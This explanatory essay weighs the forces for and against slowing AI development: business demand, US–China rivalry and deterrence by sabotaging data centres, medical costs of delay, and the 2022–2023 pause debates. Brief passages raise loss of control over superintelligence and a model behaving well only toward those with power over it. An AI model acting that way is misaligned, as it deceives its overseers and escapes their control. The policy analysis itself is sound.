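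Only 56.8 percent of Ramp's business customers paid for AI in October 2026, and the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month. But the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200, over 600 times as much, and Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A few eager buyers can pay for a lot of research while other firms are still deciding. Cotra told Narayanan that the most conservative users determine when adoption is complete, but the first explosive consequences could come from elsewhere. Slow adoption therefore means that most firms would lose less from a slowdown, but it doesn't make one likely.

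Dependence on a few buyers also makes the revenue less secure. Many of the top spenders are technology and finance companies that live on venture capital, so some of the demand for AI is paid for with investors' money. Total AI spending in Ramp's data rose only 1.65 percent in October, while the average price per token fell 21 percent in a month. By June, some companies had begun to object to their bills, and a consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

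A fall in investment would hit OpenAI sooner than Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand even before its listing. It would also affect the builders. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that its promise to pay lets other companies finance the construction. Research might not slow at once, though, because if customers left, Anthropic would still be paying for much of the capacity and its researchers could use it.

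### How quickly customers leave an older model

A developer might reply that it can't survive on revenue from existing models because customers will abandon them within months. Some evidence supports this. Between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2 to 38 percent of the tokens that Databricks customers used on proprietary models, according to Le Fil IA. Databricks counted about one new flagship model a week from May onwards.

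Newer models can also be cheaper. Databricks' price list, *Proprietary Foundation Model Serving*, puts Opus 5.5 at little more than a quarter of the per-token price of Opus 4.1. A developer that had only the older model would have to cut its price by nearly three-quarters to match the better model's price.

Revenue also depends on the models. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's sales recovered in the third quarter as demand for its more recent models picked up. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same months, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period of weaker model quality.

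Still, growth during the rough patch was 45 percent in three months. In a market expanding that fast, a seller that falls slightly behind grows more slowly before it starts losing customers. Some of the switching at Databricks was also between Anthropic's own models. Fable 5.1's share fell from 5.5 to 0.6 percent while Opus 5.5's rose, even though Fable scored best on the coding test.

Switching is harder once a firm has built a model into its own software. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey in which 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. Of those, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent found it almost effortless. But many firms don't have to switch suppliers, because they already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI and can move spending between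 them without signing a new contract. In October, 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, so at least half of those buying any AI paid both.

A developer that falls behind does, then, risk losing customers, though many would take quarters to leave and others only weeks. The risk comes from rivals with better models, so it is greatest for a developer that slows down alone. If Anthropic had stopped at Opus 5, its customers could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-6 models. They would have had no better option if every developer had stopped at that point, and each developer could have saved money on research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

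A common rule would still hurt sellers, because with no better model to offer, they would compete harder on price. GPT-6 Luna already matches Opus 5.5 on the Databricks test for about a thirty-second of the cost. Buyers would wait longer for models that can do the eight-hour tasks. The rule would also have to cover developers who give their models away, because some customers already consider those models good enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

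## From 2017: military competition between states

A rule that bound every American developer would still leave China free to go faster, and many people in Washington consider that a decisive argument against such a rule. In September 2026, after the heads of three American developers spoke in favour of slowing down, President Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

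### The security dilemma

A state that buys weapons to protect itself can make its neighbours feel less safe. They can't be sure it will use the weapons only in defence, so they arm too, and the first state responds by buying more. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can happen even if neither side wants a war.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who studied arms races, described the process with equations. In a simple version, each state spends a fixed amount for its own purposes plus a fraction, k, of what its rival spends:

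spending = own needs + k × rival's spending

If each state's own needs come to $10 billion and k is 0.5, each ends up spending $20 billion. If they grow more suspicious and k rises to 0.8, each ends up spending $50 billion, although neither has any new aim. Once k reaches 1, spending keeps rising without limit.

AI probably makes k larger. A model that finds flaws in software helps its owner fix or exploit them, and a rival can't tell from outside which the owner intends. Better general models also help both the economy and the army, so a state may react to its rival's whole AI industry as well as to its military purchases.

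By the same equation, restraint by one state would help if the other's spending responds to it. If one of the states spending $20 billion permanently cuts its spending to $10 billion, the other cuts to $15 billion. But a state that wants AI for dominance, whatever its rival does, has high needs of its own and a k near zero, so it would hardly cut back.

### Pressure to take humans out of fast decisions

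Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that rivalry also pushes armies to hand fast decisions to machines, even if both sides would prefer to keep people in charge. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. The experts worried that AI would shorten the time for decisions and make wars politically easier to start.

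Governments could deal with this problem without slowing research. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch no major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, though it reports Xi's call for AI to stay under human control. The promise would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds is involved even if he decides very little.

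### From Project Maven to the chip controls

In April 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software, but after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, it let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The project continued with other suppliers. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on one Maven contract, with the software company Palantir, to nearly $1.3 billion.

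China's government published its national AI plan in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). Most of the plan is about the economy, but it also called for AI in military command and equipment. The plan said that the leading developed countries already treated AI as a way to protect their security. A government in a security dilemma would reason this way, though one that simply wanted the technology might give the same justification.

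In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The official purpose was to hold back China's weapons development and keep its military from making decisions faster. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The controls were therefore meant to slow China's AI, not AI in general. They were still in force in November 2026, when Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy. That week the Commerce Department had also tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

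Neither the American nor the Chinese military publishes a full account of its AI spending. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, much of it for drones and other vehicles. Researchers at Georgetown University examined Chinese purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that China's military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The two figures cover different things in different years, so they can't show which military spends more.

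### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and refused to lift those limits after months of negotiation. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. In March 2026, the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

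OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter asking the companies not to. They wrote that the government was using each company's fear of the others against it, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations, ruling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the wider ban and the order to contractors. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation.

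The dispute was about how the military could use AI and had little to do with how fast Anthropic developed it. Still, the government treated a developer's caution as a danger to the armed forces, and might react the same way to a developer that held back a better model.

The episode also suggests that the largest developers get little of their money from military contracts. The Pentagon contract was worth at most what Anthropic earned in a little over two days in the first half of 2026, although the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Military rivalry probably speeds up AI more through politicians than through contracts, because politicians are reluctant to restrain their own country's companies while China is close behind.

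### The case against voluntary pauses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that voluntary pauses can't remove governments' incentives to compete. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) They consider a proposal for the major powers to stop when a model shows some dangerous ability, such as hacking, but militaries want these abilities. Without a way to check, each side would also continue for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

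Fear of defeat could lead governments to take large risks with AI. During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be dead than live under communism. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who think this way about AI would accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of it. By contrast, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate only a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

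This is a strong argument against relying on promises nobody can check, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If it succeeds, its rivals will be at its mercy, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished.

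Rival states could start by spying on the developer, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres or power stations with computer viruses, and finally with missiles. Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars. A government that expected sabotage would see little point in trying for dominance, so the threat alone might delay superintelligence.

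Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but needs care to remain stable. They want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres away from cities, and to agree not to fortify these data centres. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services. Their plan uses chip controls to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states, a different purpose from that of the controls in American policy.

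Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause, but they think states can slow the most dangerous AI research, by force if necessary.

One problem is knowing when to act. A training run aimed at world domination may look much like one for a new chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Better methods are even harder to spot, since they need no new buildings. Pruet and colleagues point out that even a finished model's abilities are hard to judge, because it may solve a problem only when it has enough computing power to think it through. A government could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it doesn't.

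Sabotage may also gain little time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer with copies of its work elsewhere might recover faster, if it could get enough chips.

The threat might not be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues show that states contemplate such attacks by noting that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be even riskier. The threat is most convincing against a single, open bid for dominance, but so far AI has advanced through many smaller steps at competing companies.

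### Whether it is a race

Calling the competition a race implies that both countries have the same goal. Some Chinese companies do want general AI. DeepSeek has said so since it was founded, and the head of Alibaba has named superintelligence as a goal. But the government has put more emphasis on getting people to use AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

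Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If China's leaders believed that superintelligence was close and that the first to build it would win everything, they would presumably buy every good chip they could get. But they may not want to depend on a country that can cut off the supply, so the small orders are only modest evidence about their goals.

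China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) notes that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. The American lead might therefore disappear within a year if the United States stopped and China didn't, and would last longer if the United States only slowed down.

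Leads in technology often don't last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one by January 2025. A follower can read published research, copy a stronger model by training on its answers, or steal secrets. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

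AI that speeds up research could make a short lead far more valuable. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes submarine-detection technology improve ten times as fast. By 2040, submarines meant to stay hidden for decades would face a century's worth of progress. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old speed.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. Armies, like firms, may take years to change how they work. A lead of a few months is therefore likely to be decisive only if AI speeds up research enormously and the armed forces can keep up with the results.

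### When winning is worth little

Grace, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because whoever builds it first might not be able to control it, so the winner may be the AI itself. Going slowly could then be the best choice even for a country acting alone, depending on how much safety the extra time adds, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, and how bad it would be to come second.

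An example with invented numbers shows how much the last of these matters. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence first has a 60 percent chance of controlling it if the country hurried, and a 90 percent chance if it was careful. Two countries going at the same speed are equally likely to be first, but a country that hurries while the other is careful has a 70 percent chance of being first. Controlling the first superintelligence is worth 100 points to a country, and neither country gets any points if the AI escapes control. The table gives one country's average score, depending on how many points it thinks it would get if its rival built superintelligence first and controlled it.

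| What the two countries do | Rival's victory worth 40 | Rival's victory worth 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hurry | 42 | 30 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | 43.8 | 27 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 52.8 | 42 |
| Both are careful | 63 | 45 |

If coming second is bad but bearable, the country should be careful whatever its rival does. If coming second is as bad as losing control, it should be careful only when its rival is careful too. Even then, both countries do better by slowing down together than by hurrying. The example assumes that care greatly improves the odds of staying in control. If care raised them only from 60 to 65 percent, a country would do better to hurry in every case.

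### Beijing and the calls for pacing

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown that would eventually include China. He also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

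The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, responded by calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, was less specific, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI, and that all parties should work together.

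Neither response shows that China would reject every limit. Amodei had asked China to help slow AI while also asking Washington to keep China behind, and a Chinese official could object only to the second request. But a country that is behind has another reason to dislike limits, since a cap on everyone's progress might stop it from ever catching up.

Both governments showed signs of interest in managing the risks. Around the time of the essay, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. American and Chinese officials discussed AI about a week later, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation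 On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which use almost the same words. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in November. The two governments would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow down. Later that month, after Xi had urged Trump to work with him on AI safety, Bessent still said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

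## From 2020: medical hopes and the cost of delay

Medicine drives AI research in two ways. Drug companies, hospitals and countries compete for its rewards, somewhat as armies compete for better weapons, and anyone who wants AI sooner can argue that people will die if it is delayed.

### From protein shapes to drug trials

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 as good as a laboratory measurement, which could take months or years. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

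Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but researchers must still test whether the molecule helps patients. By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a pill for a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. Going from finding the target to choosing the molecule took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. The trial was too small for firm conclusions. AJMC's *AI Derived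 Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the placebo group a margin of error from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. A larger trial began in September 2026, with results due in October 2029.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along. Campbell's *EADV 2026* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients in 16 weeks, against 13.9 percent for a rival pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But its discoverers combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation, and their head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

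Other candidates have failed, including one for the nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but may lose that advantage later. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those that remain pass phase 3, so about 6 in 100 pass all three. Even if every drug passed phase 1, that would rise only to about 9 in 100.

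AI has a more direct effect on care in breast-cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used a specialised program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual method, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial hasn't shown that AI screening saves lives.

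The commercial rewards are large. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib, and BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* cites a forecast that the market for psoriasis pills will exceed $5 billion by 2030. Pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) reports that AstraZeneca and the AI company insitro announced a $1.5 billion partnership in October 2026. Hospitals can also save radiologists' time, and countries can attract trials and drug companies. Most of this competition is for tools that find drugs or read scans, so it puts less pressure on developers of general models than business demand does.

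### The case against delay

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years earlier. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

If he is right, a slowdown would kill people who are alive now, many of them already ill, because the cure would come too late to save them. Most people would blame a regulator who kept a working cure off the market for a year, and it isn't obvious why a regulator who delayed its discovery by a year should deserve less blame. The extinction the regulator hopes to prevent might never have happened anyway.

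Amodei still asks developers to slow down. He thinks that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many people would die waiting for new treatments and how much the risk would fall.

### The break-even sum

Suppose AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of the world's total. A one-year delay would then cost 30 million lives. It would also save lives on average if it made human extinction less likely:

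break-even cut in risk = deaths AI would prevent during the delay ÷ world population

With 8.2 billion people, that is 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. If the delay reduces the chance of everyone dying from, say, 5 percent to 4.63 percent, the two sides balance. The result depends on what one counts:

| Assumption, for a one-year delay | Break-even cut, in percentage points |
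| --- | --- |
| AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 |
| 30 million, but AI has only a 50% chance of delivering | 0.18 |
| 30 million, each gaining 10 years, while extinction costs 40 years per person | 0.09 |
| 30 million, and extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives | 0.03 |

Counting years of life makes delay seem less harmful, because many of the people medicine saves are old. But if AI also ends ageing, those who die waiting would lose centuries of life, as would everyone who dies in a catastrophe, and the figure returns to about 0.37.

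Delay could also prolong other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that superintelligence might protect people from threats such as engineered diseases. If superintelligence would remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by 0.47 percentage points instead of 0.37.

These are small numbers, but the calculation doesn't automatically favour delay. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent, a year of safety work has to remove about one twenty-seventh of that risk to make up for 30 million deaths. If the chance is 1 percent, the work has to remove more than a third of it. If the chance is 0.2 percent, no amount of safety work would make up for the deaths unless future generations count.

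### What longer lives are worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what one-time chance of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In his model, using the AI is worthwhile if

(1 − chance of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by about half if γ is close to 1, by three-quarters if it is 2, and by seven-eighths if it is 3. Here is the highest risk worth taking:

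| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Rich people gain little from becoming even richer, so in the lower two rows growth alone justifies only a small gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Halving the death rate in Jones's model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who might die of either cancer or AI cares only about the total risk.

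In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, since more is at stake. If AI does bring medical gains, however, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

That result assumes people must take the gamble now or go without the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if people can get the same benefits later at less risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

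In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 without ageing, launching superintelligence lengthens the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 percent. If they would gain only 20 extra years, the limit is 33 percent.

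Those figures compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of launching later, much lower risks can justify a delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, rising to 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent.

The eight-month wait depends on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's basic model has one person in 40 dying each year, which fits an average of 40 years left to live. But he also puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, which is only about one person in 132 a year, because most people alive today are far from old. With that death rate, the same equations give a wait of about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since death rates rise with age, but the basic model clearly overstates the harm of short delays.

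Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In this version, the best course is often to reach general AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. The developer would have to keep the system under control during the pause, despite the temptation to use it for more AI research.

He deliberately leaves out future generations, and notes that counting them can justify very long delays. Interests differ even among people alive now. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, and an 80-year-old about 5 percent, so a one-year delay that reduced the risk from AI by one percentage point would be good for the 20-year-old but bad for the 80-year-old. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in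 present circumstances.

### How much medicine depends on the newest models

AlphaFold and the Swedish screening program are specialised systems, and neither needed the most capable general model of its day. This is some evidence that medicine could keep improving during a slowdown, though we can infer little from it about what future general models could do. Amodei's hope of curing most diseases within a decade presumably depends on AI that can do most of a biologist's work.

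Even very intelligent AI would have to wait for some steps in research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest. If machines account for 30 percent of a field's research spending, making them 10 percent more productive speeds up progress by only about 3 percent. Each further improvement adds less, unless the machines also take over more of the tasks.

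In drug development, most of the slow tasks come after discovery. *AI Meets IPF* reports that Insilico now chooses a molecule in 13 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years in the industry. That saves 17 to 35 months of a process that can take 15 years. Phase 3 trials alone last one to four years, partly because doctors have to see what happens to patients over time. A better model could still help a great deal if it picked drugs less likely to fail.

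If researchers discover a drug a year later, patients will normally get it a year later too, whether testing takes two years or ten. The delay does less harm only if promising treatments are already waiting for funding, trial participants or reviewers.

IFP, a Washington think tank, cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that could save about 3.6 million lives a year. They probably won't be ready within five years, in part because they wouldn't earn much money. Governments can speed up such work without better AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public money and faster regulation helped produce a vaccine in nine months, which IFP estimates was more than ten times the normal speed.

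Progress of this kind also weakens the case for rushing general AI. If specialised tools and better-funded trials halved the death rate on their own, the highest risk worth taking for general AI in Charles Jones's equations, with γ at 2, would fall from 29 percent to 4.3 percent, because faster growth would be the only remaining gain. Bostrom likewise expects that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting much longer.

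### Exempting medical work

Some limits on AI would barely affect medicine, even without an exemption. DeepMind trained AlphaFold in a few weeks on hardware equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors, so a cap on the largest training runs would still allow similar projects. Drug companies could also keep using the general models they already have.

A broader limit on AI research would need a medical exemption, and a carelessly written one would be easy to abuse. If it covered any model with medical uses, a developer could train a new general model, sell it to a few hospitals and carry on as before. A regulator could instead exempt only models with narrow abilities. A program that reads scans can't write software or help design its successor, and inspectors could test models for those abilities.

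A general model that could run a whole biology laboratory would probably be good at AI research too, so the limit would have to apply to it, and some cures would arrive later. Regulators could shorten the delay by letting medical researchers use such a model under supervision before its general release. This would only work if the limit applied to release rather than training, because the model would have to be trained before researchers could use it.

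IFP warns that AI that speeds up medical research could also help people make biological weapons, so a narrow medical model exempt from the speed limit would still need safety tests and, in some cases, restrictions on who could use it.

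## 2022 and 2023: the case for slowing capabilities relative to safety

People who want AI resist slowing it because of business demand, military rivalry and the hope of cures. Many people who feared that AI would kill everyone had also ruled out a slowdown, for other reasons. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, tried to change their minds in an essay in December 2022.

### Ambition for technical work, defeatism about restraint

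Grace parodies the history of the field as a conversation. Some people set out to design a godlike, perfectly good AI to prevent a dangerous one, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. When others suggest not building the dangerous machine, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

She thought that some of their reasons for dismissing a slowdown weren't really arguments. Advanced AI might give their own generation very long lives, they found the science fascinating, and they disliked sounding like Luddites or obstructing someone else's project, which felt hostile. Many also pictured slowing AI as either terrorism or an implausible agreement among all nations. She also suspected that they tended to treat any force, however small, as unlimited, so they dismissed a temporary delay as no delay and a rule that would miss one project as worthless.

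Between doing nothing and a world ban, Grace lists a wide range of actions:

- Researchers and funders can stop advancing capabilities, and try to persuade others to stop.
- Developers can publish less, or agree in advance what they will do if a model shows some dangerous ability.
- Governments can reduce the compute available for AI through rules on chip production and trade.
- Journals can certify a result and record who found it first without printing the details. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

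Large groups also coordinate without any agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people don't want to, or wears Victorian clothes, because it would look odd. If dangerous AI is bad even for the person who builds it, good information might stop most people from building it, and stigma might stop some of the rest. But the comparison with sand works only for people who accept that the danger is severe. Developers who expect large profits and a small risk will need some other reason to stop.

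Grace's main complaint was that alignment researchers worked extremely hard to overcome enormous technical difficulties, but treated each difficulty with slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She wrote that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

She also thought people overestimated the economic forces behind technology, and listed valuable technologies that societies had held back. Her argument implies that believing AI progress is inevitable helps speed it up. Someone who thinks AI will arrive on schedule whatever anyone does has no reason to turn down a job in capability research or to ask for a law, and may have a reason to build it before someone worse does. Leahy and Gabe write that too many of the people they had talked to, including investors and politicians, said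 a stop would be great but wasn't feasible, and so publicly asked only for milder measures. This would make a stop look less popular than it was. It's hard to say how much such beliefs speed up AI. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI developers would slow things down a good deal, but said she didn't have much evidence for it.

### The 2023 debate

In September 2023, six months after an open letter called for a six-month pause, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on the subject. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The announcement, *Debate series*, said that many areas of uncertainty remained. *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a summary by the writer Scott Alexander, says that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month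 pause itself.

Some participants wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator. Others wanted a total stop, or a short pause timed for just before AI became dangerous, which Alexander calls a surgical pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed any pause, arguing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that it would make alignment research worse, make later progress more sudden, and drive capability research underground or abroad.

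Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. Researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which they can't do with a human brain, and she thought training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to do harm. Several people replied that a model might behave well only towards those with power over it. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, concluded that the two sides mostly shared the same values but made different predictions. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause.

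### Whether careful developers would fall behind

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, worried that slowing AI would mainly penalise careful developers. If the public demanded limits on companies building general AI, the limits might apply to companies with safety teams but not to those that dismissed the danger and said they were just building tools. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to work remotely for laboratories in countries without a pause.

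Grace replied that hurrying makes sense only if the prize is worth having. In one of her games, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if either player builds, both lose everything with probability p. If the other player doesn't build, building is worth 9 − 20p and not building is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and not building is worth −10. So a player should always build if p is below 45 percent, never build if it is above 90 percent, and otherwise do whatever the other does.

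Grace used 50 percent and said all the numbers were made up. Most estimates of the danger are well below 45 percent, so this game on its own favours hurrying for most people.

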